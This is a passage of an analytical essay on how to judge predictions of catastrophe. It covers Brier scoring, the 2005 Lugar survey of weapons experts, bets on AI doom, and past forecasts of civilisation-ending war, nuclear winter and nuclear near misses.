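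Ball criticizes Hubinger's ten percent estimate, and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. The same lack of a record undermines a confident claim that the chance is close to zero.

An example shows the size of the disagreement. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028, a 30 percent chance that it then takes over within a few years, and a 50 percent chance that a takeover ends in extinction or lasting collapse. Together, these estimates imply a 7.5 percent chance of a technological apocalypse by this route. A sceptic who puts the first two at 10 and 5 percent, and agrees about the third, gets 0.25 percent. METR's findings are relevant to the first estimate but provide almost no evidence about the second, which accounts for slightly more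 of the thirtyfold difference.

The short dates also depend on companies continuing to develop AI at close to full speed, which Christiano and the AI Futures Project are urging them not to do. The end of 2027 will be a fair test of the forecast for the superhuman researcher if the companies keep up that pace, but not if they pause.

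## How to score a prediction of doom

To score a prediction, people need to know what event it describes, when its deadline falls and how likely the forecaster thought the event was. Hubinger's estimate of a more than ten percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade more or less meets these conditions. According to Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Jacob Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper in September 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. Coxon's warning includes an event and a deadline but doesn't meet the third condition, because "might" fits any probability above zero.

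The Doomsday Clock is even vaguer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published it since 1947 to show how close the world is to nuclear war, represented by midnight. Scouras points out in *Framing the Questions* that nobody has defined the clock's scale, so ten minutes to midnight need not mean half the danger of five. Since 2007 the clock has also covered climate change and the life sciences, which makes it harder to say what event midnight stands for.

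| Kind of prediction | Example | If the catastrophe does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Baldwin: the next war will wipe out European civilization | The forecaster was wrong |
| Probabilistic | Hubinger: over 10% within ten years | The forecaster loses a few points |
| Conditional | Christiano: about 50% within three years at full speed | It counts only if the condition held |
| Too vague | Coxon: humans might not be here in five years | Nothing follows |

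The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose events of some kind really happen with probability *q*, and a forecaster gives each of them probability *p*. The average score will be:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

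Forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who correctly believes that the chance of doom is 10 percent can expect a score of 0.09 for saying so, 0.10 for saying zero and 0.13 for saying 30 percent.

### The Lugar Survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts. The 85 who replied included a former defence secretary and a former director of the CIA. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published their forecasts for the next five and ten years. These are the ten-year figures, with the Brier score that each average forecast earns if the attack did not happen:

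| Attack within ten years | Average | Median | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world | 29.2% | 20% | 0.085 |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 32.6% | 20% | 0.106 |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 30.5% | 15% | 0.093 |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 39.8% | 40% | 0.158 |

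The forecasts of these attacks are useful for practising scoring because they concern rare disasters, come from well-informed people and have deadlines that have passed, though none of the attacks would by itself be a technological apocalypse.

Between 2005 and 2015 there was no nuclear attack, and no biological or dirty-bomb attack of the kind described. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) counts none of the four attacks, including the chemical one, as having happened since 2005. Whether that is right for chemical weapons depends on how one reads the question, which asked about "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities".

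In August 2013 a gas attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, according to L'Orient Today's *Watchdog says IS used mustard agent in 2015 shelling*. The attack was major and the deaths were numerous, but the United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian state, which denied it, and people do not usually call a government's attack in a civil war terrorism. The same problem applies to chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 that international investigators attributed to Syrian armed forces, according to the Arms Control Association.

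The terrorist group Islamic State also used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW (2024), which oversees the international ban on them, found reasonable grounds to believe that the group fired sulfur mustard at the town of Marea on 1 September 2015, a few months after the ten years had run out. Syriac Press' *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirms that ISIS used mustard* (2022) reports that the group's August and September attacks on the town injured 20 or more people and probably killed one infant, which is not "numerous fatalities". Insurgents in Iraq had come closer in 2007, when they blew up several trucks carrying chlorine. Dozens of people died, but mostly from the explosions.

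On the ordinary meaning of the words, then, the chemical attack did not happen either. That judgment is a close call, and it determines whether the experts beat someone who said one percent every time. If none of the four attacks happened, the experts' average forecasts have a mean score of 0.111, far worse than the one percent forecaster's 0.0001. If the Damascus attack counts, the experts do better, with 0.208 against 0.245. The answer would have been yes if Lugar had worded the chemical question like the nuclear one, which covered an attack by anyone.

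The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. On the nuclear question, one said zero and four said 100 percent, and the quiet decade proved those four wrong. Scouras puts the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at about 26 percentage points. That figure implies that the experts' individual scores on this question averaged about 0.15, nearly twice as bad as the score of their average forecast, because high and low guesses partly cancelled out in the average.

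Lugar said that this was not a scientific poll. He and his staff chose people whose opinions they valued, and he hoped the results would draw attention to the problem. Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal objected at the time that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because it makes their expertise more valuable (quoted in the appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras 2024). Some answers also appear to have been little more than guesses. About 16 percent of the ten-year nuclear forecasts fell between 50 and 59 percent, while the ranges just above and just below had about one percent each. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts simply wrote 50.

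### How much one quiet decade proves

On the nuclear question alone, someone who had said one percent would have scored 0.0001. The experts' score of 0.085 is about 850 times as high, but Brier scores are penalties, and the ratio of two penalties does not measure how much more believable one forecaster has become.

For that, one has to compare how likely each forecaster thought the actual outcome was. The one percent forecaster gave a quiet decade a 99 percent chance, and the experts on average gave it 70.8 percent:

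0.99 ÷ 0.708 ≈ 1.4

So the evidence favours the one percent forecaster by only about 1.4 to 1. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally in 2005 should now place 58 percent of their trust in the one percent forecaster and 42 percent in the other. A single non-event cannot shift that trust much further, because the experts also thought a non-event was more likely than not.

Using all four questions helps a little. If none of the attacks happened and the four were independent, the ratio would be 4.8 to 1. But Lugar warned that they were not independent, and he put the combined risk of at least one attack at up to 70 percent, which gives a ratio of about 3 to 1. (Booker and colleagues could not find any combination of the averages or medians that produces his 70 percent.)

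Michael Krepon, one of the 85 experts, expected too much of the five-year forecasts when he looked back at them in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). Four years had passed without an attack, and Krepon, who admitted that he was "lousy at statistics", wrote that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to be valid. But the average forecasts had left about a 39 percent chance that none of the four attacks would happen in five years, if one treats them as independent, so the estimates could be valid even if 2010 also passed without an attack.

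A high yearly rate is much easier to test. In March 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb, told a congressional subcommittee that terrorists might well set off a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. He put the chance at 20 percent for the next year and added that it "could be 10 percent". In *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis noted that 20 percent a year compounds to nearly 90 percent over a decade. He thought the true figure was about a tenth of Garwin's.

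One quiet year was weak evidence against Garwin's rate of 20 percent a year, favouring a forecaster who said one percent by about 1.2 to 1. But at Garwin's rate, the chance of 19 quiet years in a row was 0.8 to the 19th power, or about 1.4 percent. At one percent a year, the chance was 83 percent, so the evidence now favours the lower rate by about 57 to 1. Garwin's alternative figure of 10 percent gives 19 quiet years a 14 percent chance, which is low but not low enough to rule it out.

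Garwin was talking about the coming year, so he did not commit to the same rate for two decades. Someone could defend him by supposing that the danger was real in 2007 and fell soon afterwards, but they would need evidence of what changed, because the longer the danger stayed near 20 percent, the more luck the world would have needed.

### The complaint about ten percent

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) thinks that people who predict catastrophe have become harder to prove wrong. He contrasts current estimates of a ten percent chance of AI catastrophe with a prediction by the prominent international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau. In 1979 Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war and that nothing could prevent it. His credibility suffered as the years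 passed. If humanity is still here in a decade, Mueller writes, the AI alarmists will be able to boast that they were "90 percent right".

He is correct that a quiet decade would be weak evidence against a ten percent forecast, since it would favour a one percent forecast by only 1.1 to 1. The boast would still be silly, because the ten percent forecaster would have the worse score. Morgenthau is also an odd model of accountability, because he never gave a date. A stubborn defender could still tell his critics to wait, whereas Hubinger's ten years will end.

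The complaint also applies to sceptics. In 2008 Mueller himself estimated that a terrorist group trying to get and use a nuclear bomb would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success, according to Scouras. The absence of such an attack gives almost no reason to prefer that figure to one in a thousand. The Brier score cannot distinguish them either, because it treats both as practically zero. Yet a thousandfold difference in the risk of a catastrophe would greatly affect how much it is worth spending to prevent it.

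People can test a forecaster's habits. If someone gives a ten percent chance to each of 30 unrelated events and none of them happens, the evidence favours a forecaster who gave each one percent by about 17 to 1. This test works only if the events are unrelated. Seventy-nine experts answered Lugar's ten-year nuclear question, but it had only one outcome, so their forecasts amount to one test. The same would be true of thirty AI researchers who each give ten percent to human extinction. In practice, a forecaster has to build up a record on smaller events, and skill at predicting those may or may not carry over to catastrophes.

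Another approach is to ask for intermediate predictions, which can be checked before the catastrophe is due. Lugar asked how many countries would newly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 20 years, and the average answer was 7.5. At most one did. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, but it may not count as new because it was already claiming to have the weapon in early 2005. Only three of the 63 experts who answered had predicted fewer than two. Nearly all of them guessed too high, which is a better reason to distrust their sense of nuclear danger than the lack of an attack. It is not conclusive, since terrorists could in principle steal a bomb from a country that already had one.

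Forecasters can also make their reasoning testable by breaking it into steps. Matthew Bunn's dissertation, which Lewis quotes in his post, illustrates the risk of nuclear terrorism with two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of trying to get nuclear material in a given year. Taking an average over theft, black-market purchase and help from a state, an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. The group then has a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering it:

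2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 3.4% a year

At that rate, 19 years without an explosion would be slightly more likely than not, so the absence of one hardly counts against Bunn. But the same numbers imply about eleven serious attempts to get material in that time, about two of them successful, and only about a 10 percent chance that none would succeed. No success is publicly known, which suggests that the example was somewhat too pessimistic about the early steps, unless a theft has stayed secret.

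Near misses offer evidence in years when nothing terrible happens, but only if people can agree how near they were. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, both managed the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Kennedy thought the chance of war had been between one in three and even, while Bundy later put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. A forecaster can reduce such disagreement by saying beforehand what would count as a near miss and how many to expect.

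### Warnings that people heed

A defender of a failed prediction may reply that it was a self-defeating warning, one that looks false afterwards because people acted on it and prevented what it predicted. The usual example is the Year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900. Sober forecasters expected wrong bills and stalled payrolls. More alarmed ones expected power grids, banks and air traffic control to fail together, and some families stockpiled food. The United States and Russia took the risk of false missile warnings seriously enough to have their officers monitor the warning screens together in Colorado over the New Year.

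Governments and companies worldwide spent between $300 billion and $600 billion on finding and fixing the Y2K fault, by common estimates. Very little went wrong afterward, though a computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States lost the use of some spy satellite data for a few days. The programmers who had done the repairs thought the calm showed the value of their work, while critics concluded that the whole thing had been a scare.

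The calm is consistent with both explanations, but other countries provide a comparison. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less to correct their software than the United States or Britain, but also had few serious failures. If uncorrected software could bring down a modern economy, at least one of them should have been in trouble.

That is strong evidence against the predictions of collapse and weaker evidence that the repairs were a waste of money. Countries that did little still used software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Some of them relied less on computers, and engineers could often fix a fault within hours of noticing it. Many repairs were probably worth making, but those who predicted social breakdown appear to have been wrong about what would have happened without the repairs.

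We cannot compare our world with one that ignored a warning of worldwide catastrophe. A sceptic can still ask what people did in response and how it would have stopped the disaster. Lugar could partly answer this, because a programme he founded with Senator Sam Nunn had helped to eliminate 6,624 Soviet nuclear warheads by 2005 and to secure dangerous material. He wanted the survey to build support for more of this work, which may well have reduced the chance of an attack.

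Efforts to prevent an attack do not excuse the survey's numbers, however. Lugar asked how likely an attack was, not how likely it would be if governments did nothing. The experts should therefore have allowed for whatever prevention they expected, and their only excuse is that governments did more than anyone could reasonably have foreseen. Someone who says "this will happen unless you act" can more plausibly claim that the warning prevented the disaster, provided that people did act.

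### Betting on the end of the world

Economists like to settle disagreements with bets, because being wrong costs money. But someone who bets on doom cannot collect if they win. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then, even if civilization has collapsed.

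These terms don't clearly show how likely Yudkowsky thought doom was, because the bet also works as a loan. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other. Yudkowsky would break even at a 50 percent chance of doom if he valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017. But doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, and Caplan himself described the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that. Someone who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, however certain he is of doom, because doom would also prevent the bank from collecting.

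The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay after 13 years, and $100 is too little to test anyone's convictions. Yudkowsky, the borrower, was half joking. He explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else accepted such terms from him until Greg Colburn did in 2026. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030, which is equivalent to borrowing at 19 percent a year or more. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the world's last years, and he thinks doomers obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

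That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it has little force against a ten percent estimate. A ten percent chance of never having to repay a ten-year loan is worth about as much as cutting the yearly interest rate by one percentage point. Few people would remortgage their house for that, because nine times out of ten they would have spent the money and still owe it.

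People who disagree about AI can bet on outcomes that they would both survive to settle. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one such bet, on large economic changes by 2044. In August 2026, philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033.

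At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if it has a 20 percent chance of winning, and the stakes are large enough that losing would hurt. A win for his side would be good evidence that AI can transform an economy quickly, which Moll's side doubts, but it would not settle whether the same AI was likely to escape human control.

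## Predictions that war would end civilization

Baldwin's prediction is one of the easiest to check because it was about the next war, which did happen. He made it in *A Fear for the Future*, a speech to the House of Commons on 10 November 1932. He had sat for ten years on the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, so he knew what British officers expected.

Stanley Baldwin reasoned that bombers could strike any town within their range in the first five minutes of a war. Fighters might have to search a hundred cubic miles of cloud and fog to protect a single city, so "the bomber will always get through". He argued that a country could defend itself only by killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed its own. He did not trust treaties against bombing, because a nation facing defeat would use any weapon it had.

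According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he closed by telling the young men of the day that they alone would be responsible when the next war came and "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". He thought the young would get rid of air warfare if they came to feel that it was evil. No great power gave up its air force, so that condition does not excuse the prediction. A year later he was slightly more careful, telling an audience in Edinburgh that war would "probably" mean the end of European civilization, according to British Official Wireless' *Fatal to Victors*.

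Baldwin's slogan about the bomber was more accurate than his prophecy, which wrongly assumed that a society under heavy bombing would collapse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) points out that in 1932 nobody had an effective air defence. British engineers first demonstrated radar in 1935, and by 1940 it was guiding fast fighters towards German bombers. Many bombers still got through, especially at night.

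### The official forecasts of deaths from bombing

British officials put numbers on the same fear. In the first chapter of *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official history of the wartime social services, Richard Titmuss traces their forecasts to the eighteen German aeroplane raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The sixteen night raids caused 52 casualties per ton of bombs, and the two day raids caused 121. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on a forecast of 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths.

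Officials then multiplied that figure by ever larger estimates of what Germany could drop. In 1924 they expected 100 tons on London in the first day of a war. By 1937 they expected 644 tons a day, and perhaps 3,500 on the first day if the Germans tried for a spectacular opening. Titmuss found that by then most senior civil officials no longer knew where the multiplier had come from. The Home Office later raised it to 72, based on reports from a few raids on Barcelona in 1938.

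| | Official estimate before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs on large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from aircraft in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

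An appendix, *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain*, gave an estimate that implied 10,000 deaths a day. In all of September 1940, the worst month of the war, about 7,000 civilians died.

Officials overestimated some things more than others. At 50 casualties a ton, their sixty-day forecast implied about 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on Britain, but over more than five years. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss blames the forecast's error mainly on the inflated casualty rate. He partly credits the low number of deaths to evacuation and shelters, which the forecasts had helped to bring about, but he also blames the error on poor research and uncritical use of the old figures.

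The experts were just as wrong about panic. *The Expected Consequences*, his second chapter, describes a committee of eminent psychiatrists who expected three mental casualties for every physical one, which would have meant three to four million cases in six months. The police asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds they expected to flee London. There was no wave of breakdowns or panic. The government had planned much less for homelessness, and was surprised when the Blitz drove about 35 people from their homes for each civilian killed.

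Germany and Japan were harder tests than Britain. The Allies dropped well over a million tons of bombs on Germany, killing several hundred thousand civilians, and Germany kept fighting until Allied armies occupied it. American aircraft killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 with about 1,700 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries. That is close to 60 deaths a ton, far more than British officials had assumed. The pre-war forecasters were right that air forces would attack cities and that a raid could be as deadly as they feared. Baldwin had also expected scientists to make far more powerful bombs, and within thirteen years they had. But even Japan did not collapse permanently after the firebombing and two atomic bombs.

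### From Wells to Schell

The novelist H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), in which they destroy the world's great cities and the survivors form a world government. By 1945 he was old, ill and much gloomier. In *Mind at the End of its Tether*, published that year, he wrote that the end of all life was "close at hand and cannot be evaded" (quoted by the writer Gary Lachman). He described an obscure change in the conditions of existence but never explained how it would kill anyone. His argument does not depend on the bomb, though people often connect the book with Hiroshima.

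Wells was also inconsistent. In a passage quoted by the publisher of *The Last Books of H.G. Wells* (2006), he wrote that man must go "steeply up or down" and that the odds favoured down. That leaves a small chance of escape, though only for people so changed that they were no longer human. Wells set no date. He was wrong on any ordinary reading of "close at hand", but he explained so little about how the end would come that we can learn almost nothing about nuclear weapons from his error.

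In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described on an American radio programme how a hydrogen bomb wrapped in a material such as cobalt could end civilization. The explosion would turn ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating radiation and takes about five years to lose half its strength. People could not easily wait in a shelter for the worst to pass, as they can with normal fallout, whose radiation drops about a hundredfold in the first two days.

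Szilard warned that somebody could build a cobalt bomb, but he did not forecast that anyone would. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which radiation from cobalt bombs slowly reaches the last people in Australia, did more to make such a catastrophe seem like the expected future. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor objects that weather spreads fallout far too unevenly to cover the whole globe. No country is known to have built a cobalt bomb, and a weapon meant to kill everyone, including its owner's people, has little military use.

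In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist and worked for twenty years as a British official, gave an address to American scientists called *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He thought a dozen or more countries could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in about six years. If enough countries made enough bombs, he said, some would explode "through accident, or folly, or madness", and scientists knew this "with the certainty of statistical truth". He predicted that within ten years at most, "some of those bombs are going off".

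People who quote that line often leave out the condition. Snow was describing what would happen if the arms race sped up without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons. He wanted his audience to accept the smaller risk that came with an agreement. He also did not say that the explosions would end civilization.

The condition was partly met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground, and in 1968 they signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the two superpowers went on building them, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. No country used a nuclear weapon in war between Snow's prediction and the end of 1970. Accidents came closer to fulfilling his prediction. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes the conventional explosives in some bombs went off and scattered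 plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Snow's statistics were also weaker than he made them sound, because he had no estimate of the yearly chance of an explosion. To be 99 percent sure of one within ten years, he would have needed a chance of about 37 percent each year.

Hans Morgenthau was more fatalistic. He said in a 1979 conversation, which the lawyer Francis Boyle later published, that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war because the international system was too unstable to last long. He was partly right, since the system he knew ended twelve years later when the Soviet Union broke up, but there was no nuclear war. He had treated the end of the system and a third world war as nearly the same event.

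In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a full-scale nuclear war might destroy enough of the ozone layer and the living world to drive humanity extinct. He admitted that nobody could know this, but argued that people should treat the possibility as a certainty because nobody had the right to gamble with extinction. He believed that humanity would one day either destroy itself or get rid of nuclear weapons, and wrote that it was "hard to believe that it will not be soon". He said he trusted that humanity would choose to live. More than four decades later, neither has happened. Governments have cut the number of warheads by more than four-fifths since 1986 but show no sign of giving up the rest.

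### Nuclear winter

Schell wrote just before scientists proposed a more specific way for a nuclear war to kill people far from any explosion. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a paper in *Science* on what became known as nuclear winter. They argued that burning cities would produce enormous amounts of black smoke. Sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it into the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain could not wash it out and it would block sunlight for months or longer. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons might cause a nuclear winter if all the explosions were over cities.

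Landau-Taylor dismisses the models as the work of activist-scientists who wanted to frighten world leaders. Sagan did campaign for disarmament, but people who designed nuclear weapons were also interested in the question. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, made an internal study of nuclear war and climate in August 1983, according to a text reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024).

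The simple 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or oceans to moderate the cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". They now considered the probability of a global apocalypse from this cause vanishingly low, but still expected serious damage to harvests.

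The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 tested part of the mechanism. In January of that year, Iraq was occupying Kuwait and threatening to set fire to the country's oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells, and the fires burned for months. The sky over the Gulf went dark at midday and temperatures there dropped by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out of the air. It did not disrupt Asia's harvests, and Sagan later admitted that he had been wrong.

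His failed forecast is good evidence that thick black smoke does not always lift itself into the stratosphere, but it is weaker evidence about smoke from a burning city, because the wells were separate fires spread over a wide area. In a firestorm, many fires merge and draw in air from every side, which can drive smoke much higher.

Forest fires in Canada in 2017 were a better test of what happens to smoke that starts out high. Storm clouds formed by the fires carried smoke to about 12 kilometres. Over the next two months it rose to about 23 kilometres as the sun heated it, much as Sagan's group had predicted. The physicist Stephen Schiff cites satellite observations of this in *Nuclear Winter Update*. Landau-Taylor cites the same fires against the nuclear-winter models, because the smoke disappeared faster than they had predicted. Both are right about what happened, but the fires were several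 hundred times too small to show what a major war would do.

Later researchers using modern climate models have found that large amounts of soot would still be disastrous. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than two billion. energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter* gives a range of one to five billion from several studies. These figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which the researchers assumed rather than calculated from the fires. The researchers also assumed that countries would stop trading food.

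In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves. They found that in a war between India and Pakistan, most of the soot would stay low and the effect on the world's climate would be slight. Alan Robock and other supporters of nuclear winter replied that the group had modelled an area with too little to burn, so no firestorm had formed. The two sides mostly agree about what soot would do in the stratosphere but disagree about how much would get there.

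The latest official assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not settle this. The report, requested by Congress, reviews each step from the explosions to the effects on society. The committee found especially large uncertainties about the fires and their smoke, and about how people would respond. It noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and that some assumed countries would use every weapon they had. It suggested four scenarios for future research, ranging from one warhead to 2,000.

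The committee did no modelling and did not say what would follow from any of these scenarios. It recommended that researchers run several models on the same assumptions and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an Arms Control Today article about the report, Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided.

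Nuclear winter remains a plausible way for a war to kill billions, but nobody has shown that it would. A famine that killed five billion people would leave about three billion alive, and none of the crop models covers whether the survivors could rebuild.

### Two near misses

War has not ended civilization, which could mean that the forecasters exaggerated the danger or that the world was lucky. People who think it was luck usually cite near misses, two of them more often than any others.

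In the best-known version of the B-59 incident of October 1962, Vasili Arkhipov stopped his captain from firing a nuclear torpedo at American warships. Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, a communications officer on the submarine, whose account appeared in Russia in 2002. Orlov remembered Captain Savitsky shouting that they would sink the Americans even if they died themselves. But in his account, Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted both Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface, without a vote in which one man held out.

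Arkhipov himself described the danger differently in 1997. He thought the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced at night, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns and blinding the officers with searchlights. A captain who took this for an attack might have dived at once and fired. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya, who collected the submariners' testimony, notes that other veterans of the mission doubt Savitsky ever gave the order to prepare the torpedo. Nobody disputes that the situation was dangerous, and the Americans did not know the submarine carried a nuclear weapon. But the evidence for how close the crew came to firing consists of conflicting memories that nobody wrote down for decades.

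A nuclear torpedo would not necessarily have led to a general war, either. On the same day, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed that the United States should bomb the missile site responsible for such an attack, but Kennedy decided to wait. The destruction of a fleet would have been much harder to ignore, but his decision shows that people could still stop escalation after one side had fired.

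The other famous case happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was watching for signs of an American attack. Relations were terrible, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

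Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not believe the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the radar operators had seen nothing. He later said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

People often call Petrov the man who saved the world, but Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thinks this is too simple. Petrov could not launch anything, and the alarm would have gone to senior officers who had access to other information. Podvig argues that the Soviet leaders would not have launched on a satellite warning alone, and would have waited for radar to confirm it or for the first explosions. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer and expert on nuclear command, thought that frightened leaders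 with only minutes to decide might well have ordered a strike. He considered the incident the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war.

Podvig and Blair disagree about whether the other safeguards would have worked. Suppose a false alarm had to get past three people or systems, and each would wrongly let it through one time in ten. If they failed independently, one false alarm in a thousand would start a war. But in 1983 the same fear of an American attack affected everyone in the chain. If one person was more likely to believe the alarm, so were the others, and the chance of war was higher than one in a thousand, though nobody knows by how much.

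### Luck, deterrence and restraint

The rival explanation is that leaders avoided nuclear war because they feared retaliation. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought this fear made nuclear-armed countries unusually careful with each other. The Cuban missile crisis is evidence for his view, because Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way to avoid war. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

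Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because countries also refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo that grew stronger after 1945. Mueller has long argued that nuclear weapons made little difference, because leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want to repeat it.

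All of these explanations account better for the absence of a deliberate war than for the absence of an accidental one. A leader who fears war can still believe a false alarm, and deterrence adds to that danger by giving each side a reason to keep missiles ready to launch at short notice. Someone can therefore believe both that deterrence worked and that the world was lucky on a few occasions.

The absence of nuclear war so far gives some evidence about the annual risk. Seventy-seven years have passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a nuclear war between two armed sides became possible. If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 2 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year 93 percent. The record is strong evidence against rates as high as Snow's,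 even allowing for the fact that only survivors can make this calculation, but weak evidence for choosing between 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The real rate has surely varied, since one week of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 was more dangerous than most entire years.

Snow and Morgenthau were therefore wrong to be so sure, even if the world avoided war by luck. Calling an event certain when it has a one-in-three chance is a bad forecast whether or not the event happens. Schell's more modest claim, that a war was possible and the world might never recover from it, remains almost as persuasive as when he made it.

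### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known measure of the danger, but it is not a forecast. It began as a cover illustration for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who designed it, set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she thought it looked good.

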